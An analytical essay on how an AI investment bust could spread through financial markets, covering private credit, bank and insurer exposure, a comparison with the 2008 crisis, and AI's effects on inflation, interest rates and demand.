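A downgrade of Oracle to junk could raise borrowing costs for companies outside AI, because Oracle has so many bonds. S&P cut its rating in July to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. According to Zhao, Oracle then had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance. If Oracle were downgraded to junk, funds that hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell, and many of the buyers would be high-yield investors.

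The high-yield market is worth about $2 trillion, according to the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. If Oracle's bonds were downgraded to high-yield, they would equal about 6% of that market. To make room for them, investors might sell the bonds of a healthy hotel chain, which would then pay more to borrow. The sales might not happen immediately, because Bloomberg classifies bonds by the middle rating of three agencies and some funds can wait before they sell.

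### How sound companies could lose access to credit

Lenders that cannot tell which borrowers are in trouble may charge all of them more. Suppose a lender wants to earn 5% after losses and recovers half its money when a borrower defaults. If it expects 2% of borrowers to default, it has to charge 6.1%. If it later expects 10% to default, it has to charge 11.1%. A company that could earn 9% on a new factory would borrow at 6.1% but not at 11.1%, even though nothing about the company has changed.

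Raising the rate further may not help the lender. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss argued in 1981 that the borrowers most willing to pay a high rate tend to be the riskiest, because they have little to lose. Past a certain point, a lender does better by turning borrowers away than by charging them more. If many lenders reach that point at once, the result is the "corporate credit freeze" that the BIS fears.

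Large companies with cash could wait out a credit freeze. Smaller companies would suffer more, and the BIS points out that they account for a large share of job creation. Many of them now borrow from private credit funds instead of banks.

Those funds might be steadier lenders than the BIS suggests. The FSB notes that private credit lending stayed stable during the Covid-19 pandemic, while companies issued far fewer high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (loans to companies already heavily in debt). Most private credit funds lock in their investors' money for years, so they don't have to sell when markets fall. But governments gave borrowers extraordinary support during the pandemic, and private credit is much larger now.

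### How much private credit has gone into AI

Estimates of AI's share of private credit range from 4% to 34%:

| Source | What it measures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Loans outstanding to AI-related companies | almost 8% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | New direct loans to AI-related companies in 2025 | about 4% |
| BIS, June 2026 | AI and information technology in direct lending funds' portfolios | about 15% |
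| FSB | AI-related sectors' share of private credit deals in 2025 | 34% |

The almost 8% that Aldasoro and colleagues found in January amounted to more than $200 billion. They counted companies that the data provider PitchBook labels as artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. The BIS's 15% covers all information technology, including ordinary business software, so the difference between the two figures doesn't mean that AI lending doubled in five months.

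The FSB's figure, which comes from the OECD, is harder to reconcile with the others. It covers new deals, which can change faster than the stock of old loans, but Aldasoro and colleagues found an AI share of only 4% for new loans in the same year. The OECD probably defines AI more broadly or counts different kinds of deals, and the FSB does not say whether the share is by number or by value. The trend is more useful than the level. AI's share of deals was twice its average over the previous five years.

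Even BIS estimates of the technology share differ. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) cites an estimate that companies selling software by subscription accounted for about 19% of all direct loans at the end of 2025, more than the share the BIS gives for AI and information technology combined. A company that sells billing software to hospitals could count as technology, health care or cloud computing, depending on the classification used.

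Loans to AI-related companies look ordinary apart from their size. These companies paid about the same spread as other borrowers (6.2 percentage points against 6.1), pledged collateral about as often (46% of loans against 48%) and borrowed for almost as long. But their average loan was almost twice the $90 million average for other companies, so each default would cost lenders more.

Only about a fifth of private credit funds lend to AI-related companies, and the average fund has about 5% of its loans in them. If that average includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies must have about a quarter of their loans there on average. An AI bust could seriously harm those funds while most of the industry loses very little.

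If a quarter of the $200 billion defaulted and lenders recovered half, they would lose $25 billion. The FSB estimates that the private credit market was worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024, so the loss would be less than 2% of it. That is too little to freeze lending unless lenders also became frightened or investors wanted their money back.

The potential losses are growing, however. The FSB cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that private credit will provide $800 billion for AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2028. At the same rates of default and recovery, lenders would lose $100 billion. Much of the $800 billion would go to separate vehicles that own data centres, so a count of loans to AI companies could miss it.

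### When investors want their money back

Some private credit funds let investors withdraw money every quarter, usually up to a total of 5% of the fund. The funds' loans last for years and are hard to sell, so the limit protects the funds from having to sell them cheaply. Retail investors, who are more likely to use such funds, now provide around 13% of the money in US private credit, up from almost nothing a decade ago.

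In early 2026 several funds received withdrawal requests above their limits, particularly from wealthy individuals. Some enforced their limits, which the FSB thinks may have encouraged further requests. An investor who wants $50,000 back and expects to receive half of what they request has a reason to ask for $100,000. Other funds paid out more than they had to. Avalos and colleagues report that one large fund exceeded its limit for the first time.

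Withdrawals can reduce lending even if no borrower defaults. A fund that pays out 5% of its investors' remaining money every quarter returns 18.5% of the original amount in a year. Suppose it began with $100 million from investors and $100 million of debt. To keep its debt equal to its investors' money, it has to shrink its loans by $37 million. It can do this by not relending the money that borrowers repay, but then a company whose loan falls due has to find another lender.

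### Loans that AI itself could endanger

Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, whose customers pay regular subscriptions. AI threatens some of that income because it can replace a product or make it cheap for a competitor to write a similar one.

Avalos and colleagues measured this risk at business development companies (BDCs), US funds that lend mainly to small and mid-sized firms. Unlike most private credit funds, BDCs must report every loan. Some trade on the stock exchange, and others sell shares to wealthy or retail investors. At the end of 2025, about 170 BDCs had lent some $115 billion to software companies, around a fifth of all their lending. About three quarters of the software lending had gone to makers of products such as productivity and automation tools, which AI can replace most directly.

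Fewer than 1% of the BDCs' software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for their other loans. But these figures end in 2025, and some borrowers can add interest to their debt instead of paying it. A company that does this with a $100 million loan at 10% interest owes $133 million after three years without having missed a payment.

BDCs did not charge software companies more for the extra risk. Spreads for software and other borrowers had fallen to about the same level by late 2025. Avalos and colleagues say that BDCs may choose only software companies as safe as their other borrowers, or that competition between lenders may have made BDCs careless.

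Losses would probably reach many funds at once. About 60% of the software lending goes to firms that borrow from at least seven business development companies (BDCs), up from less than 10% in 2015. The five largest BDCs hold around 37% of the loans.

The BDCs' low leverage would help them absorb those losses. Suppose a BDC has a dollar of debt for each dollar of its investors' money, and a fifth of its loans are to software companies. If a quarter of the software loans default and the BDC recovers half of what it is owed on them, it loses 5% of its investors' money. A bank with the same mix of loans, and $10 of loans for every dollar of its owners' money, would lose 25% of its owners' money.

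Most of the loans also have collateral and rank ahead of the borrower's other debts. This protection may be weakest when lenders need it, because a software company's main assets are its code and customers, which both lose value if AI replaces the product.

Software loans are in danger if AI succeeds, whereas data centre loans are in danger if it disappoints. A fund that has both is partly protected, since one group should do well when the other does badly. But both can fail if AI works well and competition makes it very cheap:

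| Outcome | Software loans | Data centre loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI works well and customers pay enough for it | at risk | safer |
| AI works well but becomes very cheap | at risk | at risk |
| AI disappoints | safer | at risk |

Even in the last case, a software company could struggle to replace an old loan if lenders had become afraid to lend to anyone.

### How banks and insurers could lose money

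Banks lend to private credit funds mostly through credit lines, which a fund can draw on when it needs cash. National authorities reported about $220 billion of these lines to the FSB, including unused amounts. Estimates from commercial data go as high as $500 billion. The $220 billion is less than 0.5% of the banks' assets. A study by Hong Kong's central bank found a median of 0.2% across large banking groups, though one group had lent 4.4%.

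Banks have good protection on many of these loans. A bank might lend a fund $65 million against $100 million of the fund's own loans to companies, so the company loans would have to lose more than 35% of their value before the bank lost anything.

The same protection can force the fund to sell loans. If its loans fall in value to $90 million and the bank still lends only 65% of their value, the fund can borrow no more than $58.5 million. It has to repay $6.5 million, and may need to sell loans to do so. The bank is safe, but a fire sale could lower the value of other funds' loans and force them to repay debt too.

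In a panic, banks could also face many requests for cash at once, as borrowers drew on their lines together. Banks provide credit lines to companies that borrow from private credit funds, and the BIS noted in March that they also provide funding lines to data centre vehicles. The FSB cites research finding that five banks provide 63% of bank lending to BDCs, so a few banks would have to supply most of the money that BDCs drew.

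Insurers are less likely to need cash suddenly, because much of what they owe policyholders isn't due for decades. Private credit makes up less than 5% of insurers' assets in most countries, though a rough estimate for North American life insurers is 10%.

The greater risk is at life insurers with links to private equity firms, which often run private credit funds too. US insurers with private equity backing owed policyholders nearly $900 billion by the FSB's latest count, up from $67 billion in 2012. Insurers of this kind had about 27% of their portfolios in structured securities, such as bundles of corporate loans, compared with 12% at other large insurers. Some private equity owners earn fees for managing the securities their insurers hold, and could be tempted to leave the insurers with loans that other investors don't want.

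Lenders may discover such connections only after a borrower fails. When First Brands and Tricolor went bankrupt in 2025, some banks had lent to the companies, to funds that had lent to them, and to other investors who stood to lose money. Some insurers had promised to cover losses if the companies defaulted. The creditors came from 11 jurisdictions. Markets recovered quickly from both failures, but both were mid-sized companies in the car business, and lenders had no reason to think that hundreds of other companies were about to lose their largest customers.

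## How far the comparison with 2008 holds

Most lenders can survive losing money on a few borrowers, but in 2008 many could not, because they had very little money of their own and had to repay their own debts within days. To compare that crisis with an AI bust, we need to know who would bear the losses as well as how large they would be.

### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

US house prices fell by more than a quarter after 2006, and many people with subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) stopped paying. Banks had bundled these mortgages into securities, then bundled parts of those securities into new ones. When the losses came, nobody could tell which banks held them.

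Losses alone do not explain the 2008 crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in 2012 that the dotcom crash destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, at least as much as the housing bust, but caused only a mild recession. Dotcom shareholders had mostly lost their own money, whereas owners of mortgage securities had often borrowed to buy them.

At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities. Its assets were therefore worth about 33 times its equity, and a 3% fall in their value would have wiped out that equity. It also borrowed as much as $70 billion overnight, so its lenders could withdraw almost a fifth of its funding on any morning. They began withdrawing it in March 2008, and Bear Stearns survived only because JPMorgan bought it with the Fed's help.

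High leverage also forces firms to sell assets when they lose money. Suppose a firm's assets are L times its equity and its lenders won't let that ratio rise. If it loses $1, the most it can hold in assets falls by L dollars, but the loss has reduced its assets by only $1, so it has to sell another L − 1 dollars' worth. At Bear Stearns's level of leverage, each dollar of losses would have forced about $32 of sales.

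Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy in September 2008 spread the panic to lenders with few losses. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that investors treated almost like a bank account, had about 1.2% of its money in Lehman's debt. When it could not repay everyone in full, investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds. Those funds had been lending to companies for days or weeks at a time, so companies with no connection to mortgages struggled to borrow.

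### March 2020

The BIS's other precedent, the Covid-19 market crash, began with very few bad loans. As lockdowns spread, businesses and investors all wanted cash at once and sold even US government bonds, which people usually buy in a panic. The S&P 500 fell 34% in less than five weeks. Credit spreads on high-yield bonds roughly tripled, to about 11 percentage points.

The Fed bought about $800 billion of government bonds in three weeks, and on 23 March 2020 it promised to buy corporate bonds too. Large companies could soon borrow again, although the Fed eventually bought only about $14 billion of corporate debt.

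In 2020 a promise of cash was enough because most companies were sound and needed only to get through the lockdowns. In 2008 banks had suffered permanent losses, and governments had to put in new capital. An AI bust could involve both a cash shortage and permanent losses. Central banks could probably relieve the shortage, but they could not create demand for unneeded data centres.

### Comparing the numbers

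| | Before the 2008 crisis | AI finance in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt | $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages, 10.9% of US GDP | Over $1.1 trillion of publicly traded AI debt, about 3.4% of US GDP |
| Assets per dollar of the lender's own money | $33 at Bear Stearns | Generally no more than $3 at a business development company |
| When lenders can leave | Often the next day | After more than five years for most bonds, four to eight years for most private credit funds |
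| Collateral | Homes, which lost over a quarter of their value in about six years | Often chips, whose rents can halve in two years |
| Main borrowers | Households with poor credit records | Hyperscalers, along with much weaker neoclouds and AI labs |

The subprime figures come from an ECB comparison reported by the Catalan newspaper Ara. The ECB compared subprime lending with the whole US private credit market, which it put at about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Relative to GDP, private credit is about half as large as subprime lending was. But most private credit has nothing to do with AI, and subprime was only part of the problem in 2008. Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes, and lenders also lost money on many mortgages that weren't subprime.

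The Fed's estimate of $1.1 trillion, reported by Yicai, is a better match for subprime because it covers only AI debt. It leaves out private loans, which would add at least $200 billion, and commitments that do not count as debt. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB found more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies. This is about 12% of US GDP, more than subprime mortgages in 2006.

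Some of the $4 trillion in commitments are payments from one of the eight companies to another, because the group includes Anthropic, the cloud companies that sell it computing power, and Nvidia, which sells chips to those cloud companies. The companies will also get chips and buildings for their money, and these will be worth something even in a bust. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole $4 trillion as debt. But the companies have to pay even if they no longer want what they ordered, so the debt on their balance sheets understates what they could lose.

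Lenders to AI companies have worse collateral than mortgage lenders did. A house is still useful after 30 years, while a chip loses much of its value in the time it takes to repay an ordinary business loan. But the borrowers are financially much stronger. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the recorded debt of seven large technology companies at just over $800 billion. Amazon's operations alone brought in about a fifth of that in the year to September.

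### Why lenders would run more slowly

The largest difference between AI finance and 2008 is how long lenders have committed their money. Someone who owns a ten-year Alphabet bond can sell it to another investor but can't ask Alphabet for the money back. Bear Stearns had to find new lenders every morning to keep the assets it already had.

AI companies need new lenders to keep building, so a sudden loss of confidence would stop new data centres long before it forced hyperscalers to sell existing ones. That would be closer to the BIS's "protracted investment bust" than to a repeat of 2008. Neoclouds would be in more danger than hyperscalers, because they have less cash and may need to refinance old loans as well as raise money for new projects.

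Off-balance-sheet vehicles differ in the same way. In December 2007 Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from such vehicles to prevent fire sales and downgrades. The vehicles relied heavily on short-term debt that investors had stopped renewing. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB thinks hyperscalers could also have their vehicles' debts move onto their balance sheets if earnings disappoint, but only "gradually". Meta could afford to take on the debt of the Hyperion venture in Louisiana for now, since its cash and securities are worth about three times as much.

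Nvidia and Alphabet have guaranteed other companies' rent, and AIG is a worrying precedent. The insurer had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities. Both kinds of promise cost the guarantor most when the whole industry is in trouble. But AIG had to hand over cash when the securities fell in price, before most had defaulted. The demands for cash began in 2007, and by September 2008 AIG needed an $85 billion loan from the Fed. A guarantor of rent usually pays only after the tenant stops paying, so it has more time to raise money or find another tenant. The companies have not published all the terms, and some contracts could require payment sooner.

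Investors are also less trusting than they were in 2007, when many bought mortgage securities mainly because they had the top credit rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Bond investors already demand higher spreads from hyperscalers, and six ECB economists list ratings that the market may not believe among the similarities with 2008. This similarity is partly reassuring, because a downgrade of Oracle to junk would surprise few investors, given what they already charge to insure its debt.

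### The case that a bust would be contained

In their January Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to the economy and financial stability "appear moderate". They pointed to the locked-up money in private credit funds and to how little the average fund had lent to AI companies. The Bulletin gives their own views, so the more worried tone of the BIS's June report does not necessarily mean the institution changed its view.

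Torsten Slok (2026) develops the argument about locked-up money in a paper for the ECB's annual forum. He argues that a data centre with a useful life of 20 years is better funded by a pension fund that has to pay pensions in 20 years than by bank deposits that savers can withdraw overnight. He also cites research that found insurers helped to stabilise prices in downturns. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, one of the largest private credit managers, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His argument about runs is still sound, but it applies much better to the building than to the chips inside it. Locking up the money also doesn't protect the pension fund from losses on the investment.

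Banks are in a better position too. Yicai reports that the Fed found their capital close to record levels. The largest US banks now have common equity of around 13% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with about 5.5% in early 2009.

According to EconoTimes, the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in AI finance. That figure includes utilities and private credit vehicles, many of which would survive an AI bust. Suppose 10% of the $1 trillion defaulted and the banks recovered half of it. They would lose $50 billion, less than a fifth of the roughly $270 billion that US banks earned in 2024. If 30% defaulted, at the same recovery rate, they would lose a little over half a year's profit. Such losses would hurt some banks badly and probably reduce lending, but the banking system as a whole could absorb them.

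### Why the risk has grown

In October 2025 the IMF's then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies were not financing the boom with debt. The IMF did warn that shares could fall sharply in a "disorderly correction", as quoted in the Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) added that an abrupt fall could force investors to unwind leverage. In April 2026 the IMF still thought the effect of an AI slowdown on financial stability "appears modest currently".

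Gourinchas's reason is now out of date. Companies issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. AI's share of investment-grade bonds from US companies outside finance rose from under 6% to about 31%, according to Yicai. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI bonds to make up about 8% of investment-grade issuance this year. This share is much lower than Yicai's, but the Bank counts only hyperscalers and compares them with a broader market, so the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. The Bank also expects hyperscalers' issuance to more than double from 2025.

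Debt has become a large part of circular financing too. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a company that received the money got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, and both their shares in the company and the debt would lose value. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) quotes Jason Wu of the IMF warning of a "triple whammy".

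Hedge funds are the investors most likely to sell quickly. Yicai reports that their leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013 and that a small number of funds account for most of it. To keep its leverage constant, a fund with assets worth five times its own money has to sell $4 of assets for each dollar it loses. Bear Stearns would have had to sell far more for each dollar lost, but hedge funds often hold similar investments and may sell them on the same day. Vamvakidis and Wu say that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares, so a fall in those shares could force some of these investors to sell other assets.

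Lenders can end up short of cash even when they do not face a run. Private credit funds have promised to lend some of their borrowers money on demand, and a worried borrower might take all of it at once. A fund that has to make these loans has less to lend to anyone else.

The results of the IMF's latest stress test of the world's banks are also slightly worse than last year's. In the adverse scenario, banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18%. A bank can fall below the requirement without failing, but it may have to lend less. Some of these banks have growing links with non-banks.

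All this partly supports Zhang Tao, the BIS official who told the South China Morning Post that a correction could be faster than past banking crises. Lehman went bankrupt 13 months after credit markets first froze in 2007. In March 2020, share prices and corporate bonds crashed within weeks, and they could do so again if AI fell short of expectations. But private loans rarely trade, and fund managers can take months to write them down. A bust might therefore begin with a very fast fall in share prices, followed by slower credit losses.

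### What other authorities concluded in autumn 2026

All four of the large institutions that reviewed financial stability that autumn considered AI a major risk, but they worried about different things.

The IMF now counts an AI correction among its three main concerns, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. According to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the IMF believes these risks need not threaten financial stability by themselves but could become systemic if market weaknesses amplified them. This is close to the BIS's argument, which also treats leverage and opaque lending as amplifiers. The IMF has become more worried since Gourinchas's remark.

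The ECB made the most direct comparison between AI and 2008, writing that the rapid shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". But it was less worried than the BIS about banks. Its November review says that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could suffer through their links with non-banks. According to Ara, the ECB had also acknowledged that private credit has less debt and more long-term funding than subprime lending did. Some of its economists sound more worried in a blog post. Central Banking's *Europe’s stability at risk if AI bubble bursts* reports their warning that a correction could freeze European financial markets and that current interest rates would make it harder to limit the damage.

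The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) focuses on several problems happening at once. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to others. For instance, a fall in AI shares would be more dangerous if hedge funds were already selling government bonds. The report cites a recent case in which hedge funds apparently sold French government bonds and pushed up yields, though the trouble barely spread to other markets. It concludes that the British financial system has been resilient.

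The Fed was the most reassuring about banks and measured AI debt in the most detail. It also asked market contacts to name the main risks to US financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. The Paper's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026) reports that 87% of them named AI, up from 50% in May. That category also includes cyberattacks that use AI, so the figure doesn't show how many expect an AI bust. Respondents mentioned AI most often, but Yicai reports that they expected the worst damage from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt.

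## What AI does to inflation and interest rates

Central banks could soften an AI bust by cutting interest rates, but would be reluctant to while inflation is high. For now, the AI boom is adding to inflation. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in their July Bulletin that AI could raise prices at first and lower them later, as productivity gains spread. But the boom could end before those gains arrive, and the oil shock of 2026 may force central banks to raise rates in the meantime.

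### Higher prices now

Data centre developers are ordering chips, electricity, copper and building work faster than suppliers can expand. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that several Federal Reserve policymakers said in November that this demand was adding to inflation. US smartphone prices had risen in October at the fastest pace on record.

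Computers and other consumer electronics have become more expensive too. Aldasoro and colleagues found that US export prices for goods with high AI content rose markedly over two years, while the prices of other goods fell or barely changed. The BIS says demand for computing power is also pushing up electricity prices.

AI's direct effect on inflation is modest. Suppose households spend 1% of their budgets on phones and computers and 2.5% on electricity. If the price of phones and computers rises by 30% and the price of electricity by 8%, inflation rises by half a percentage point. That matters to a central bank with a 2% target, but the effect disappears after a year unless prices keep rising.

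AI also raises inflation less directly, because shareholders who have become richer spend more on everything else.

Higher interest rates barely change what a data centre has to earn, so they do little to slow construction. A central bank that wants less total spending therefore has to get most of the reduction from home and car buyers and from smaller companies that need loans.

### The oil shock

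The war in Iran pushed the price of Brent crude up by 67% in less than two weeks, to a peak of $120 a barrel. According to the BIS's June chapter, global inflation had risen by half a percentage point since the war began. In his speech the same day, Hernández de Cos put the rise at one percentage point, perhaps because he had newer data. Plastics and fertilisers had become about 50% more expensive, and such increases take months to reach shops.

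Central banks often "look through" an oil shock, leaving interest rates unchanged. Higher rates cannot produce more oil, and if the oil price jumps and then stays at the new level, inflation falls back by itself after a year. The danger is that workers demand higher wages to make up for more expensive fuel, and companies raise prices to cover the higher pay.

The BIS simulated a 50% rise in oil prices to see when a central bank should stop looking through such a shock and holding its interest rate. In the "acute" scenario, the rise fades by 40% a quarter, so oil is only about 6% more expensive after a year. In the "severe" scenario, it fades by 5% a quarter, and oil is still about 41% more expensive. The longer the shock lasts, the more inflation a central bank accepts by holding its rate, and the less of the output loss it prevents. The results are worse still if companies base their prices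 on past inflation.

The outcome may be milder than in the 1970s or 2022. Some economies use less than half as much energy per unit of output as they did two decades ago, and workers have less power to demand higher pay than they did after the pandemic.

Even so, the Fed raised its rate in September for the first time in three years. In August its chairman, Kevin Warsh, had said that increases were possible if inflation did not fall (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *Fed's Warsh*). In October the Fed held its rate at about 3.9%, though two officials voted for another rise (Rugaber, 2026, *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation*).

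Oil could therefore help to end the AI boom even if AI's customers keep paying, because higher rates could bring down AI share prices.

### Productivity later, or a bust first

If AI makes workers more productive, it should eventually hold prices down. Suppose wages rise 3.5% a year and output per hour rises 1.5%. The labour cost of each product then rises by about 2%. If AI adds half a percentage point to productivity growth, the median of the estimates that Aldasoro and colleagues collected, that cost rises by only about 1.5%.

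In a 2024 paper quoted by the Japanese economics blog himaginary, BIS economists wrote that AI could ease inflation in the near term and raise it later, as it lifted demand. But they added that central banks would have to raise rates quickly if households and companies anticipated the extra growth. Such anticipation is closer to what happened, since investors bid up AI shares and companies built data centres years ahead of most of the productivity gains.

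An AI bust would push inflation down. Orders for chips and building work would drop, and households would spend less as their shares lost value. The central bank would want to cut rates, but rate changes take a year or more to have their full effect. If it had raised rates to cool the boom, much of the effect could arrive after the boom was over. And if high oil prices were still keeping inflation at, say, 4%, a quick cut could convince people that the bank had given up on its inflation target.

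Aldasoro and colleagues write that a central bank will keep rates too low if it mistakes a spending boom for a lasting rise in productivity, and too high if it makes the opposite mistake. They suggest moving gradually and watching the data. That is sensible while the boom lasts, but it would be too slow for a bust in which shares and credit collapse within weeks.

### The natural rate of interest

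A central bank judges whether its interest rate is high or low by comparing it with r-star, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. If r-star is 1% and people expect inflation of 2%, an interest rate of 3% is neutral. If r-star then rises to 2% and the central bank keeps its rate at 3%, policy becomes one percentage point looser. Companies and households will borrow more, and inflation will probably rise.

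Nobody can observe r-star. If people expect inflation of 3%, the Fed's 3.9% rate is about 0.9% after inflation. That real rate restrains the economy if r-star is 0.5% and stimulates it if r-star is 1.5%.

Economists usually expect faster growth to raise r-star. In a standard model,

r* = ρ + γg,

where g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ measures how impatient people are, and γ measures how much they dislike having their spending change over time. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. If γ is 1 and AI raises growth by half a percentage point, r-star rises by half a point too.

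Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson made a similar argument in November. If AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, he said, companies will want to invest more, and their demand for funds will push up interest rates.

*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the bond investor PIMCO, says existing evidence gives little support to the idea that faster productivity growth raises r-star. PIMCO thinks AI may lower r-star over the medium term, because people who are worried about the future save more. PIMCO has an interest in this view, since its existing bonds gain value when rates fall. But its argument is reasonable, because the formula above leaves out the fear of losing one's job.

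### The BIS's four scenarios

The BIS explores the longer run in Box C of its June chapter, using a model from "Transformative AI, demand bottlenecks and R-star" by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who also wrote *The AI investment race*. The BIS cites the paper as an unpublished manuscript and apparently had not published it by early December, so outsiders cannot yet check its equations.

In the model, the economy produces goods by completing many tasks, and AI can take over a growing share of them. There are two kinds of household, workers and capital owners, and owners spend a smaller part of any extra income. Companies invest in innovation and automation only if they expect enough profit to cover the cost. The BIS sets features such as profit margins, and how long an innovator keeps its advantage, at standard estimates. It then varies how many tasks AI can automate and how much innovation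 depends on consumer spending. This produces four scenarios:

| Scenario | Growth | Labour's share of income | r-star | Inflation pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | stays at 2% a year | falls less than in a demand bottleneck, if at all | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | permanently higher by a fixed amount | falls less than in a demand bottleneck, if at all | rises | up |
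| Transformative AI | keeps accelerating | falls towards zero | rises | up |
| Demand bottleneck | rises, then falls below 2% | falls, but not towards zero | rises, then falls below its level before AI | up, then down |

The BIS says even the bounded boost would be a permanent rise in growth not seen since the Industrial Revolution. The transformative scenario may be milder than it sounds, because the BIS plots growth up to 2060 on a scale that stops at 5% a year, well below China's growth rate in the 2000s.

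The last column depends on what central banks do. Hernández de Cos said in June that inflation will probably rise if r-star rises "and monetary policy does not keep up". If a central bank notices the change and adjusts its rate in time, inflation can stay on target.

The BIS gives no probabilities for the scenarios. Three of the four look alike in the first years, with faster growth and a higher r-star. A central bank that raised rates in response could not know whether it would later have to cut them again. The BIS says the outcome for r-star depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces those profits and how fast AI products and equipment become obsolete.

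*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios that run only to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. A central bank would struggle to tell such small changes from ordinary fluctuations.

### How lost wages could hold back growth

Economists have written much more about AI's effect on supply than about who would buy what AI produces. The BIS tries to address the second question with its idea of a demand bottleneck.

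Suppose an economy has an income of $100 billion. Workers spend 95% of what they earn and owners spend 60%. Companies then automate some jobs, which moves $10 billion from workers to owners (all of these figures are invented):

| $ billion | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' income | 60 | 50 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 50 |
| Workers' spending | 57 | 47.5 |
| Owners' spending | 24 | 30 |
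| Total consumer spending | 81 | 77.5 |

Now suppose a company can develop a new AI product for $1 billion and expects the product to earn a profit of 1.25% of consumer spending, before subtracting that cost. Before the job losses, that profit would have been $1.01 billion, so the product was worth developing. Afterwards it would be only $0.97 billion, so the company drops the project. If many companies do the same, innovation slows even though the technology still works.

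*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies may keep automating even when this damages their own market. In a market shared equally by ten companies, one might save $600,000 by replacing workers, who then spend $900,000 less there. That company loses only $90,000 of sales, because its competitors lose the rest. Each company therefore gains by replacing workers, but if all ten do it, together they lose more in sales than they save in costs. In the paper's model, companies do this even when they can all foresee the loss.

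Falk and Tsoukalas therefore find too much automation, whereas the BIS's scenario ends with too little. The two results are compatible because a company can ignore the small effect of its own layoffs on its sales and still cancel a project when layoffs across all companies have shrunk the market.

### Who else could do the spending?

In the example, automation only moves income from workers to owners. If it also raised total income by about $5.8 billion, and owners received all of the increase, their extra spending would offset the drop in workers' spending. The bottleneck is therefore most likely if AI replaces many workers but is only slightly more productive than they were.

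Workers can also earn more while their share of income falls. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* that wages depend on both total output and labour's share of it, so they could rise or fall. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, workers would earn two thirds more than before. Shops depend on how many dollars their customers have, which a falling labour share alone does not determine.

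Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth, because machines could build more machines. They are less sure that automating research alone would do so. Their framework, like most work on the subject, assumes that demand keeps up with supply.

Investment could fill the gap for a while. Owners in the example save more after automation, and if they spend the extra savings on data centres, total demand does not fall. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) starts, like the BIS, from the fact that owners save more as they grow richer, but reaches a more hopeful result. Their savings lower the return that investors require, which makes it cheaper to build more capital. But in its model high share prices help sustain this process, and a loss of confidence can cause a crash. Data centres also have to sell their services to someone eventually,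 even if the first customers are other companies.

Caballero's result also complicates the usual link between growth and interest rates, since capital can grow quickly while the required return falls.

Governments could also move some of the money back to workers. Suppose automation raised total income to $105 billion and owners received the extra $5 billion. Consumer spending would be $80.5 billion, and a transfer of about $1.4 billion from owners to workers would restore it to $81 billion. Falk and Tsoukalas find that taxing capital income would not stop companies from automating too much. The tax could still pay for such a transfer, although a heavy tax on profits might also discourage innovation.

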